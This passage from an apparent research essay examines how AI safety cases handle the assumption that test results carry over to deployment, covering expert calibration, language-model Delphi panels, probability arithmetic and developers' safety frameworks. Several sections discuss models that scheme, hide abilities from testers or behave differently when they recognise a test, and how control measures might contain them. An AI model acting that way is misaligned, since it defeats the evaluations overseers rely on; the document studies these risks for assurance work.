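By a deliberately cautious measure, even the average superforecaster in the study could reliably use only about 11 equal probability categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. The study therefore gives little reason to trust an ordinary expert who claims to distinguish 95% confidence from 99.75%, as a reviewer with 20 assumptions might need to do.

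Forecasting questions also differ from safety assumptions. The organisers had to word each question precisely enough for a judge to record the answer later, while an assumption such as "the tasks are representative of real attacks" may never have a clear answer. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, whereas an AI system might stay in use for years. The forecasters were volunteers who could practise on many questions and learn how they had done.

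Safety assumptions might be easier to judge than future events, because whether a system has a dangerous ability is partly a fact about the present. Friedman and colleagues expected present facts to be easier to judge, though they had no data to confirm this. However, an AI system might behave differently because it is being tested, a problem that forecasters don't face when they predict what North Korea will do.

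### Overconfident and inconsistent experts

Asking people for a number can also make their judgement worse. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Giving their own probability estimates as numbers made the professionals more overconfident, especially the poor estimators. But receiving someone else's numerical estimates before a decision made them less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information, contrary to the common fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless.

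Overconfidence does the most damage when a decision requires near certainty. Take again a release with a benefit of 1 if the evaluation-to-deployment assumption is true and a loss of 99 if it is false, which breaks even at a credence of 99%. If claims that an expert rates at 99% are true only 90% of the time, the expected value is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9.

An error of nine percentage points therefore turns an apparently neutral decision into one with an expected loss nine times the size of the benefit. The same error in a credence near 50% would matter much less here, because the expert would already have rejected the release.

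An expert who judges the same evidence twice should also give about the same figure both times. Cyra and Górski's experiment with 31 master's students is one of the few to measure this for assurance arguments. About ten students worked on each type of argument step, and their repeated answers differed from their first answers by 0.62 to 1.03 points on a five-point scale.

Graydon and Holloway report these figures as root-mean-square differences, which give large changes extra weight. A value of 0.62 would result if 38% of answers moved by one point and the rest stayed the same. If every answer moved by one point, the value would be 1, slightly below 1.03. Answering at random both times would give a value of 2, so the students' answers were much more consistent than random ones. But a one-point change is large on a five-point scale.

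The experiment is probably better evidence about single judgements than about the best experts can do. The participants were students, and each type of step had only five examples. Averaging several people's answers would remove some of the inconsistency, but not any error they all shared. The task also differed from rating an assumption, because the students judged how well given premises supported a conclusion, whereas someone assessing an assumption has to start from the evidence about the system.

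Research on the accuracy of professional judgement is mixed. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which subject experts often struggled to beat simple formulas, but they also cite one that found forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports to be surprisingly well calibrated. Assurance practitioners therefore have reason to doubt their inputs, but people do not always fail at this kind of task.

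### The Bay of Pigs and the Challenger

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs privately agreed that the chance of success was about 30%, but their written report described it only as "a fair chance". General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, and in 1977 Gray still regretted that he had not insisted on figures.

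This is good evidence that a vague phrase can hide a probability that people have already agreed on. It doesn't show that 30% was accurate, since a plan with a 60% chance of success can also fail. Kennedy might have gone ahead even if he had known the figure. The story also doesn't help with cases where experts have no figure to report.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite this story alongside the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of misplaced trust in numbers. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

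The shuttle programme eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' number was reasonable and the managers' was absurd. The story shows that a precise figure can give false comfort if nobody asks where it came from. It does not show that words would have worked better, because the engineers also expressed their worries about the cold in words, and the launch went ahead.

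The flight record could not have settled the argument beforehand. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, so the early successes fitted both estimates well. The accident then favoured the engineers' figure over the managers' by nearly 800 to 1:

(0.99²⁴ × 0.01) / (0.99999²⁴ × 0.00001) ≈ 786.

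A single event can discredit an extreme probability, although it provides little evidence about a moderate one. If a developer claims 99.999% confidence in the evaluation-to-deployment assumption and the assumption fails, that one failure will be enough to show that the figure was bad, but the harm will already have happened.

Neither story shows how often words or numbers mislead people, since both became famous because they ended in disaster.

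### What structured elicitation can do

Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for getting better probabilities from experts. Analysts usually combine some of the following:

- **Calibration questions.** Experts answer questions to which the analysts know, or will soon know, the answers. An expert might give ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the true value. If only half of the ranges do, the expert is overconfident.
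- **Delphi rounds.** Experts give estimates and reasons separately. A coordinator shares these anonymously, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague.
- **Performance weights.** Analysts give more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions. In a well-known method by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the weight also depends on how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that an expert cannot succeed by giving uselessly wide ones.

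The forecasting tournament provides some of the best evidence for such methods. The Good Judgment Project, the research group that won it, randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about an hour and covered topics such as base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). Untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.189, compared with 0.136 for trained people in teams. The project also pooled many people's forecasts, gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and then moved the combined figure further from 50%.

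Training, teamwork and practice were also associated with a greater ability to make fine distinctions. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference once Friedman and colleagues had controlled for general forecasting skill. Safety engineers who dislike probability could therefore probably learn to use it better.

To apply these methods to the evaluation-to-deployment assumption, analysts would need calibration questions that resemble it. Trivia or election questions might show who is generally overconfident, but not who understands how attackers use AI systems. A better question might be "What percentage of the tasks that this system failed will an outside team get it to complete within a month?" Analysts would have the answer within a month, and predicting it takes the same kind of knowledge as judging the assumption.

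Experts' estimates often converge over Delphi rounds, but they can converge on a wrong value, especially if the experts have all read the same test logs. A coordinator can reduce this problem by asking experts for their first estimates before they see anyone else's, and by reporting the spread of the final estimates as well as the average.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer thousands of forecasting questions, so researchers can measure their accuracy much faster than a person's. The main difficulty is that a model may have seen the answer to an old question in its training data. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by using questions about events that have not yet happened. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of about 0.08 compared with 0.10 for the best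 model. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026, though with a wide margin of error.

Like the human tournament, the benchmark is limited to questions whose answers researchers can look up later. Good scores would make a model's probability for a safety assumption more credible, but they would not test that probability directly.

Ten copies of one language model are much less independent than ten experts, so agreement among them adds little evidence. This matters for proposals such as the one by Barrett and colleagues, who used language models as the whole panel in a Delphi exercise on a safety case. A model may also share blind spots with the system it is assessing, particularly if the same developer trained both. Reviewers should hesitate to rely on a closely related model to estimate how likely it is that a system deliberately underperforms in tests.

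### How to find out whether the credences carry information

Developers could test their reviewers by asking them, before each release, to assign probabilities to claims that will later prove true or false. For example, reviewers could estimate the probability that no outside team will get the system to complete any of ten listed attack tasks within 90 days, or that the system's success rate on users' real requests will be within five percentage points of its rate in tests. After a few years, researchers could compare the probabilities with the outcomes.

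The credences would carry information if they passed three tests:

- They should have a better Brier score than a simple rule that gives every claim the same probability, equal to the share of similar claims that held in the past.
- Rounding them into "likely" and "unlikely" should make them less accurate. If it does not, the extra detail is worthless, however carefully the reviewers chose it.
- Separate groups of reviewers with the same evidence should give similar figures, and so should the same group when it repeats the task some months later.

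Moderate credences would be fairly easy to test in this way, but very high ones would not. Suppose reviewers rate a series of independent claims at 99.75%. They would need 59 correct claims in a row to reject, at the usual 5% significance level, the possibility that such claims are true only 95% of the time. To support the 99.75% figure itself to the same standard, they would need about 1,200 in a row. Developers could get more claims by recording many for each release, but claims about one system tend to fail together, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims.

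A good record on these claims would be most useful for doubts that later evidence can resolve, such as whether attackers have better tools or whether the tasks cover the uses that matter. It would be much less useful for assessing whether a system behaves differently when it detects a test, because such a system might hide an ability from outside testers too. The claim that it lacks the ability would then look correct, and the reviewers would get credit for a mistake.

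## How AI safety cases handle the assumption that test results carry over to deployment

Most published safety cases for frontier AI state the assumption that test results carry over to deployment in words, without giving it a probability. Feakins finds that nearly all of this literature argues qualitatively. An early example is the cyber template that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024, which later researchers have used to study the effect of adding numbers.

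### The wording of the cyber template

Near the bottom of the template's argument, the developer claims only that the system did not score above a baseline called the Cybersecurity Apprentice "during evaluation". Near the top, the developer claims that the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards". Barrett and colleagues point out that a reviewer can give the lower claim a probability of 1, because it follows directly from the test record. Nearly all the doubt is therefore in the steps from "during evaluation" to "any realistic setting".

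The template also has to deal with new kinds of attack. Testers cannot measure a system's ability to carry out an attack nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues relied on monitoring after release. Feakins criticises them for supporting this claim with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the template with invented details, mainly to study confidence, and did not present the result as a strong case.

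In one step of the argument, the developer observes that no earlier attack of a new kind has cost more than $1 billion within seven days of its detection, and concludes that a new attack made with AI will not either. This resembles the assumption that test results carry over to deployment, but it relies on past attacks instead of tests. The inference could fail if AI made attacks spread faster than any on record.

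Barrett and colleagues suggested a new category, contextual doubt, for uncertainty about events outside the developer's control. They linked it to the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work safely. An engineer can limit a driverless car to motorways in daylight, but a general-purpose AI system has few such limits, so its developer has to consider a much wider range of conditions.

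Monitoring doesn't remove this doubt. If the developer is unsure whether monitoring would catch a new kind of attack, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk. But the harm from an unknown kind of attack is hard to estimate, so Barrett and colleagues thought developers might have to argue instead that society, or the system's users, could recover from it.

### Fifty copies of a language model as experts

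Barrett and colleagues wanted probabilities for the template's eight defeaters but had no access to human experts, so they ran a Delphi exercise with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as economist or technology futurist.

After each round, every copy received a summary of the whole panel's answers. The exercise ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds. This weighting is odd for a Delphi exercise, because the purpose of the rounds is to let experts change their minds.

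They tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions all appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, and its probabilities were less extreme. It tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed, although this narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.053).

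The panel's answers about the defeaters suggest that it was poor at telling likely claims from unlikely ones, and good calibration doesn't show otherwise.

| Defeater | Estimated probability | Bears on the link from tests to deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | Yes |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | No |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | No |
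| Combined scores miss real abilities | 68% | Yes |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% | No |
| Evaluators may choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% | Yes |
| The developer has a limited view of enhancements to the model | 62% | Yes |
| The model schemes and gets round fine-tuning | 19% | Yes |

Each figure is the probability that an investigation would confirm the doubt. Seven of the eight are within 11 percentage points of each other, so they do little to help a developer decide which doubts are most serious. The exception is the figure for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. For that figure, a language model was estimating how likely language models are to deceive their testers.

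If the five doubts about the link from tests to deployment were independent, the probability that none of them is justified would be

0.27 × 0.32 × 0.34 × 0.38 × 0.81 ≈ 0.9%.

Even if the doubts overlapped as much as possible, it could not exceed 27%. These figures are very low, but they describe an unfinished template, not a real system. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to eliminate or reduce most of the doubts with more work.

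They ran the exercise ten times, and the results for each defeater had a standard deviation of only four to seven points. They saw this consistency as an advantage over human panels. It shows that another team could reproduce the figures, but the figures could still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. They expected the approach to become more useful as models improve, and in the meantime recommended human experts, with or without help from models.

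### From seven components to one figure

Barrett and colleagues then calculated confidence in one small part of their expanded case, using inputs they assumed "for the sake of illustration" rather than inputs from the panel of language models.

The claim was that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. It had three subclaims, each with its own evidence and sideclaim.

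| Subclaim | Probability given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh component was a sideclaim that these activities follow one another without delay, with a confidence of 0.8.

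The 0.7 in the last row is for another version of the evaluation-to-deployment assumption. The developer has successfully rehearsed an emergency shutdown, and the sideclaim is that the rehearsal represents real conditions. It might not, because executives might come under pressure to keep the system running in a real emergency. The trial therefore includes a number for this kind of assumption, but the number is made up and the assumption is about how a company behaves.

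Multiplying the three subclaims gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 21.8%.

Including the seventh component reduces this to 17.4%. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, the seven doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is 0.

If the developer had left out the sideclaim about the rehearsal, the product would have been about 25% instead of 17%. Under this method, a developer can raise the final figure by not mentioning an assumption. Barrett and colleagues recognised the general problem that a more thorough case has more components, and each one with any doubt lowers the result.

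They also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence. If all seven components have the same confidence p, the two rules require

p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.27% and p = 1 − 0.05 / 7 ≈ 99.29%.

Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. The developer would have to reduce the doubt about the rehearsal sideclaim from 30% to 0.7%, roughly fortyfold. A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment, and with 50 components, each would need about 99.9% confidence. Barrett and colleagues thought even 99.3% would be extremely difficult to justify for any claim in the fragment, and noted that 95% overall might still be too low for a dangerous system.

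Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett and colleagues concluded that the final figure is useful for comparing arguments but not as an absolute measure of confidence. They thought a more realistic goal was for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks.

### Choosing which doubt to investigate

Barrett and colleagues also proposed a way to use such figures to plan investigations. The developer starts with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument or would require large changes. With equal weights, each remaining doubt gets the score

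(probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence from answering it) / effort.

They compared a doubt about slow detection with the doubt about the shutdown rehearsal. Using assumed values again, the scores were

(0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 ≈ 1.38 and (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85,

so the developer should investigate detection first.

The calculation treats the doubt about the rehearsal inconsistently. Barrett and colleagues describe it as a doubt about the sideclaim, but when they suppose it has been answered, they raise the probability given the evidence from 0.8 to 0.9 and leave the sideclaim's probability at 0.7. On these numbers, the developer would have answered the objection that the rehearsal was unrealistic without becoming more confident that it was realistic.

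Adding the probability to the gain also favours doubts that are likely but minor. The panel gave scheming a probability of 19%. If answering this doubt would raise confidence by 0.5, the sum would be 0.69, compared with 0.83 for the doubt about detection, so scheming would rank lower if both took the same effort. Multiplying the two terms would reverse the order, with 0.095 for scheming and 0.06 for detection. Multiplication seems better for the evaluation-to-deployment assumption, where some of the most damaging doubts may be fairly unlikely. Barrett and colleagues did warn that the choice of weights matters and advised developers to test its effect.

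### Why the product rule was exact

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the calculation with their newer method, which uses a rule suited to each step. They found that multiplication was exactly right for this step.

The subclaims are not independent, since the same staff and budget may support all three activities, but the calculation does not require independence because each step's confidence is conditional on the earlier steps. The five days for updating the safety case begin when the developer detects the attack, so 0.81 is the confidence in that step given successful detection. The figure of 0.56 is likewise conditional on the earlier steps having worked. The sum-of-doubts result of 0 is still a valid lower limit, but it is needlessly cautious.

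Their figure of 21.772% leaves out the sideclaim about delays. They say an analyst should multiply by confidence in any sideclaim as usual, and doing so for this one would bring the result back to 17.4%.

The product is also exact only for the claim that the developer meets all three deadlines. The developer could miss one and still finish within seven days, for example by taking two days to detect the attack, three to update the safety case and one to remove the system. The probability of finishing within seven days could therefore be higher than the product.

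Bloomfield and Rushby describe the three subclaim figures as estimates, although Barrett and colleagues had calculated them from assumed values. Bloomfield and Rushby's re-analysis therefore establishes which arithmetic suits this step, but it is not evidence that a real developer would have a 22% chance of removing a dangerous system in time.

### Starting from the probability of failure

Reviewers can start with the probability of the failure that worries them most and ask what further evidence would make it acceptably small, instead of calculating confidence from the bottom of an argument up.

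Suppose the worry is that a powerful system is scheming. After favourable tests and some study of the system's internal workings, reviewers put the probability at 3%. They are willing to accept 0.25%. In odds, they need to move from 3:97 to 0.25:99.75, which requires a likelihood ratio of

(3 / 97) / (0.25 / 99.75) ≈ 12.

The developer therefore needs new evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the system is honest as if it is scheming.

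More tests of the usual kind would provide little of this evidence, because a scheming system would try to pass them. If an honest system passes a test 99% of the time and a scheming one passes 90% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The developer would need 27 independent passes to reach a combined ratio of 12, and the passes would not be independent, since a system that can recognize one test can probably recognize similar ones.

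The developer could instead argue that the system is under control, meaning that it could not do serious harm even if it were scheming. If uncontrolled scheming would certainly lead to disaster, the controls would need about a 92% chance of working, because a 3% chance of scheming multiplied by an 8% chance that the controls fail is roughly 0.25%. The developer would then have to justify the 92% figure, and tests of the controls may also be unrepresentative of deployment.

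This approach depends heavily on the starting figure. A reviewer who began at 1% would need a likelihood ratio of 4, while one who began at 10% would need about 44. Evidence that satisfied the optimist could fall far short of convincing the pessimist. But the two could see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when both have only signed a statement that the risk is acceptable.

A safety case also needs reasons that an outside reviewer can check, so a low probability of failure is not enough. Long experience with similar systems may make an expert 97% sure that a system is honest, even if the expert cannot set out the reasons for a reviewer.

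### A return to established safety practice

Feakins objects to relying heavily on tests at the time of release. In many AI safety cases, the developer argues that a system is safe because nobody could find anything wrong with it, whereas an aircraft manufacturer argues that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. Manufacturers do test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but this is one step among many. On this view, a safety case should begin with development and continue until the system goes out of use.

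Engineers who work this way first identify the hazards, then eliminate those they can and make the others less likely or less harmful. They record what they did, and a named person or organisation, called the risk owner, decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Feakins gives the example of an AI system that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. This ability comes partly from the training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

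Keeping important information about weapons out of a model's training data makes the safety case less dependent on the assumption that test results carry over to deployment. It gives the developer a reason to expect that the model lacks weapons-related abilities, and that reason doesn't depend on how the model behaved in a test. This is compatible with assigning probabilities to assumptions, because a reviewer who does so can treat the missing training data as additional evidence.

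But developers mostly rely on tests to learn whether their other measures work. Feakins cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from more than 10% to less than 1%, and suggests that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Those percentages come from experiments, so a risk owner who takes "less than 1%" as the rate in real use is still making the evaluation-to-deployment assumption.

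Feakins doubts that many quantitative methods from older industries will work for systems as complex and uncertain as AI. British regulators often require a developer to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the developer may stop when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins recommends this principle partly because multiplying probability by severity does not work when the possible harm seems infinite, as with human extinction. But judging whether a cost is disproportionate still requires a rough idea of how much risk the measure would remove.

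### What it means when a system recognises a test

Frontier models can recognise tests at rates well above chance. The experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research found a clearer effect of this recognition on the models' behaviour than the work on open-weight models did.

If a system often recognizes that it is being tested, this limits how much a good test result can prove about its behavior in deployment. It does not show that the system behaves differently there, since a person may know they are taking a driving test and still drive as they always do.

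Let r be the share of test runs in which the system recognises the test, and m the share of all runs in which it misbehaves. Let k be the rate of misbehaviour when it recognises the test, and u the rate when it does not. Then

m = r × k + (1 − r) × u.

In the worst case, the system never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so k is 0 and u is m / (1 − r). The table shows this worst case for a system that misbehaves in 1% of test runs.

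| Share of tests the system recognises | Highest possible rate of misbehaviour when it does not recognise a test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 99% | 100% |

If recognition makes no difference to behaviour, the true rate of misbehaviour is 1% in every row. It could be lower than 1% if the system misbehaves more when it recognises that nothing is at stake. So with a recognition rate of 80%, the test result cannot rule out a true rate of 5%, but it doesn't show that the rate is 5%.

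Researchers can do better by comparing the system's behaviour in runs where it recognised the test with its behaviour in runs where it did not. This is difficult when the system recognises most tests. If it recognises 99% of 1,000 tests, only ten unrecognised runs remain. A system that misbehaves in 26% of unrecognised runs would still behave well in all ten about 5% of the time. The ten runs might also be unusual in other ways, such as involving simpler tasks.

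Recognition is also hard to measure. A system may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, in which case a count based on that reasoning is too low and the worst case is worse than the table suggests. If researchers ask the system directly, the count can be too high, because a system that can answer the question might never have considered it unprompted.

How much it matters that a system recognises a test depends on the claim. Recognition weakens an inability argument only if the system responds by performing worse than it can. For a claim about honesty, any change in behaviour could matter. Even if a system never recognised a test, doubts about elicitation and the choice of tasks would remain.

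### How well developers state their assumptions

Safety cases concern particular systems, but many developers also publish frameworks, which are general policies for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

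One criterion was whether developers acknowledge the assumptions behind their measures against losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, because it recognised that such measures rest on assumptions, for example about how a model tends to behave. But it did not state the assumptions behind each measure. Meta acknowledged indirectly that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable.

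Several other criteria concern parts of the evaluation-to-deployment assumption.

| What the framework should do | Best score | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumptions behind measures against loss of control | Google DeepMind, 50% | Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less |
| Justify that testers bring out the abilities that attackers could | OpenAI, 90% | Five scored 0% |
| Allow for improvements to a model after its initial training | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | Most did not describe this |
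| Track changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing abilities | Google DeepMind, 50% | Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less |

Leading developers are much better at describing how they try to make tests realistic than at stating what they must assume if the tests are not realistic enough.

The frameworks also express confidence mostly in words. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required safeguards at one level to make it "highly unlikely" that people with realistic resources could consistently extract dangerous information. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, used the same phrase about model theft. Google DeepMind associated its critical capability levels with a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". Two reviewers could easily accept such a phrase while assuming quite different probabilities, as readers of climate reports did with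 "very unlikely".

According to Stelling and colleagues, no developer stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, or set a clear measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it regarded its work on that risk as exploratory.

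These scores measure what companies commit to in one type of document. Stelling and colleagues did not count system cards or research papers, where a developer might discuss its assumptions in more detail, and they could not check what companies do in private. They used a deliberately demanding standard, and their scoring involved judgement. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its scores apply to an older version.

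A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Copying competitors would help less with stating assumptions, because Google DeepMind, which sets the best example, acknowledges only in general terms that assumptions exist.

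## What is lost when the link from tests to deployment is accepted without a probability

When a developer accepts the assumption that links tests to deployment without giving it a probability, a decision-maker can learn how risky the system is if the assumption is true, but not how risky it is overall. The missing probability also makes it harder for reviewers to respond to new evidence, choose what to test next, combine several doubts and check their own judgement later.

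An exact probability would help with each of these tasks, but reviewers can sometimes manage with a label such as "negligible doubt" or a range such as 93% to 97%. They could also answer just the break-even question of whether the assumption is likely enough to justify the decision.

### Total risk

Let p be the developer's credence in the assumption, H the risk of serious harm if the assumption holds, and F the risk if it fails. The total risk is

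R = p × H + (1 − p) × F.

This is an average of the two risks, weighted by how likely each situation is. Bloomfield and Rushby call it "chain of confidence" reasoning and credit it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to nuclear-plant software, *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018). In their version, p is the probability that the whole assurance argument is correct.

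*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to catastrophes that scientists consider very unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

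A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

The figures in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose the risk that an AI system contributes to a serious cyber attack is 0.1% a year if test results carry over to deployment, and 10% a year if they don't. The decision-maker will tolerate at most 1% a year.

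| Credence in the assumption | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 100%, or plain acceptance | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.1% |

A developer who accepts the assumption without assigning it a probability would report a risk of 0.1%. Giving it a 95% probability makes the risk six times as high, which is still tolerable, but at 90% the risk is above the limit.

If the assumption is 95% likely to be true, about 84% of the total risk comes from the possibility that it is false. Even if the developer reduced the risk when the assumption is true from 0.1% to zero, the total would fall only from 0.6% to 0.5%.

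Herd and colleagues allow conditional claims, so the developer could avoid overstating safety by writing "0.1% a year, if test results carry over". But a deployment decision needs an overall figure. If the developer also gives the 10% chance that test results don't carry over, the decision-maker knows only that the total risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, and can't tell whether it is below a limit of 1%.

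The label "negligible doubt" would help only if everyone agreed how small a doubt has to be to count as negligible. A range of probabilities might be enough. If the credence is between 93% and 97%, the total risk is between 0.4% and 0.8%, so the decision-maker can approve the release. If the credence could be as low as 85%, the total risk could be as high as 1.6%, and the decision-maker would need to know more.

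The 0.1% is a poor estimate of the risk of deployment, but the developer can still conclude from it that the known risks are small and that further work should concentrate on the assumption. The physicist Lisa Randall, quoted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), wrote that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if its underlying assumptions are much more uncertain, which is too strong for this case.

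### Objections to the formula

If an argument gives a risk close to zero, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because the true risk can hardly be lower. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the argument suggests.

An AI developer's estimate may not be that close to zero, and tests can also overstate the risk, since testers might give a system better tools than any attacker has. The 10% must therefore be an average over all the ways the assumption could fail, some of them harmless. If 90% of those ways carry a 1% risk and the other 10% carry a 91% risk, the average is 10%, but a developer who writes only "10%" hides that difference.

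A more serious objection is that the developer may have no good way to estimate F. Ord and colleagues say that the probability of disaster given a flawed argument is usually even harder to judge than the probability of a flaw. In the AI example, with a credence of 95%, the total risk would be 0.2% if F were 2%, but 2.6% if F were 50%. The developer therefore can't determine the total risk just by giving the assumption a probability.

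Accepting the link without a probability doesn't avoid this difficulty, because someone still has to decide whether to release the system. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the Challenger disaster, argues that decision-makers often have only rough and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. Because doing nothing is also a choice, they have to work with these probabilities whenever they cannot avoid choosing.

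Very rough figures can still be useful when the reported risk is extremely small. Ord and colleagues considered the possibility that they were wrong to raise a reported risk from one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who gives them only a 10% chance of being right should still use about one in ten million, which is a hundred times the reported figure.

A developer loses little by leaving out an assumption's probability when the risk is similar whether or not the assumption holds. If the yearly risk were 5% when the assumption holds and 10% when it fails, a 5% chance that it fails would raise the total only from 5% to 5.25%.

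### How sure the developer has to be

Setting the total risk equal to the tolerable limit T gives the break-even credence:

p = (F − T) / (F − H) = (10 − 1) / (10 − 0.1) ≈ 91%.

The decision-maker can therefore ask whether the assumption is at least 91% likely. Reviewers with credences of 94%, 97% and 99% can all say yes without settling their disagreement or giving an exact figure. The question is hard only for someone whose credence is close to 91%.

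The answer depends heavily on how bad it would be if the assumption failed.

| Yearly risk if the assumption fails | Credence needed to stay within 1% |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | Any |
| 2% | 53% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 99.1% |

A developer who isn't sure enough can therefore try to make failure less harmful. Suppose the developer at first offers the system only to vetted users and can withdraw it quickly, and this reduces the risk after a failure from 10% to 2%. The break-even credence drops from 91% to about 53%, even though confidence in the tests hasn't changed. The developer then needs good evidence that the risk after a failure is only 2%.

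Physicists used a similar approach when they assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. Their main argument was that any black hole would decay almost at once. They added that a stable one would probably keep its electric charge, and that a charged black hole would not be dangerous. Finally, they argued that if stable, neutral black holes could quickly destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would already have produced some that destroyed stars astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the combination much stronger than any one argument alone, because if one fails, the next still offers some protection.

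Ord and colleagues nevertheless wanted more analysis. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, a tolerable limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows about a 1 in 6.5 million chance of a disaster that kills everyone. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. To stay within the limit, the chance of disaster if this argument is seriously flawed would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it.

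They chose these figures for illustration and admitted that nobody had much idea of the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed. A physicist could fairly reply that a mistake in a proof of safety does not make a disaster at all likely. The calculation doesn't settle this, but both sides can see that they disagree about whether 0.15% is too low.

A break-even question is also less useful when the required credence is close to 100%. Most people can probably tell whether they are more than 53% sure of something. But if the developer needs 99.1%, reviewers have to distinguish 98% from 99.5%, and the forecasting research gives little reason to trust an ordinary expert to do that.

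### When new evidence arrives

Suppose the reviewers approve the release with 95% credence in the assumption. Early users then report that the system can solve some problems similar to those it failed in tests. The problems may be easier than they look, so the reports don't prove the assumption false, but the reviewers think such reports are five times as likely if it is false as if it is true.

The odds in favour of the assumption were 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. They fall to 19 to 5, which is a credence of about 79%. The total yearly risk becomes

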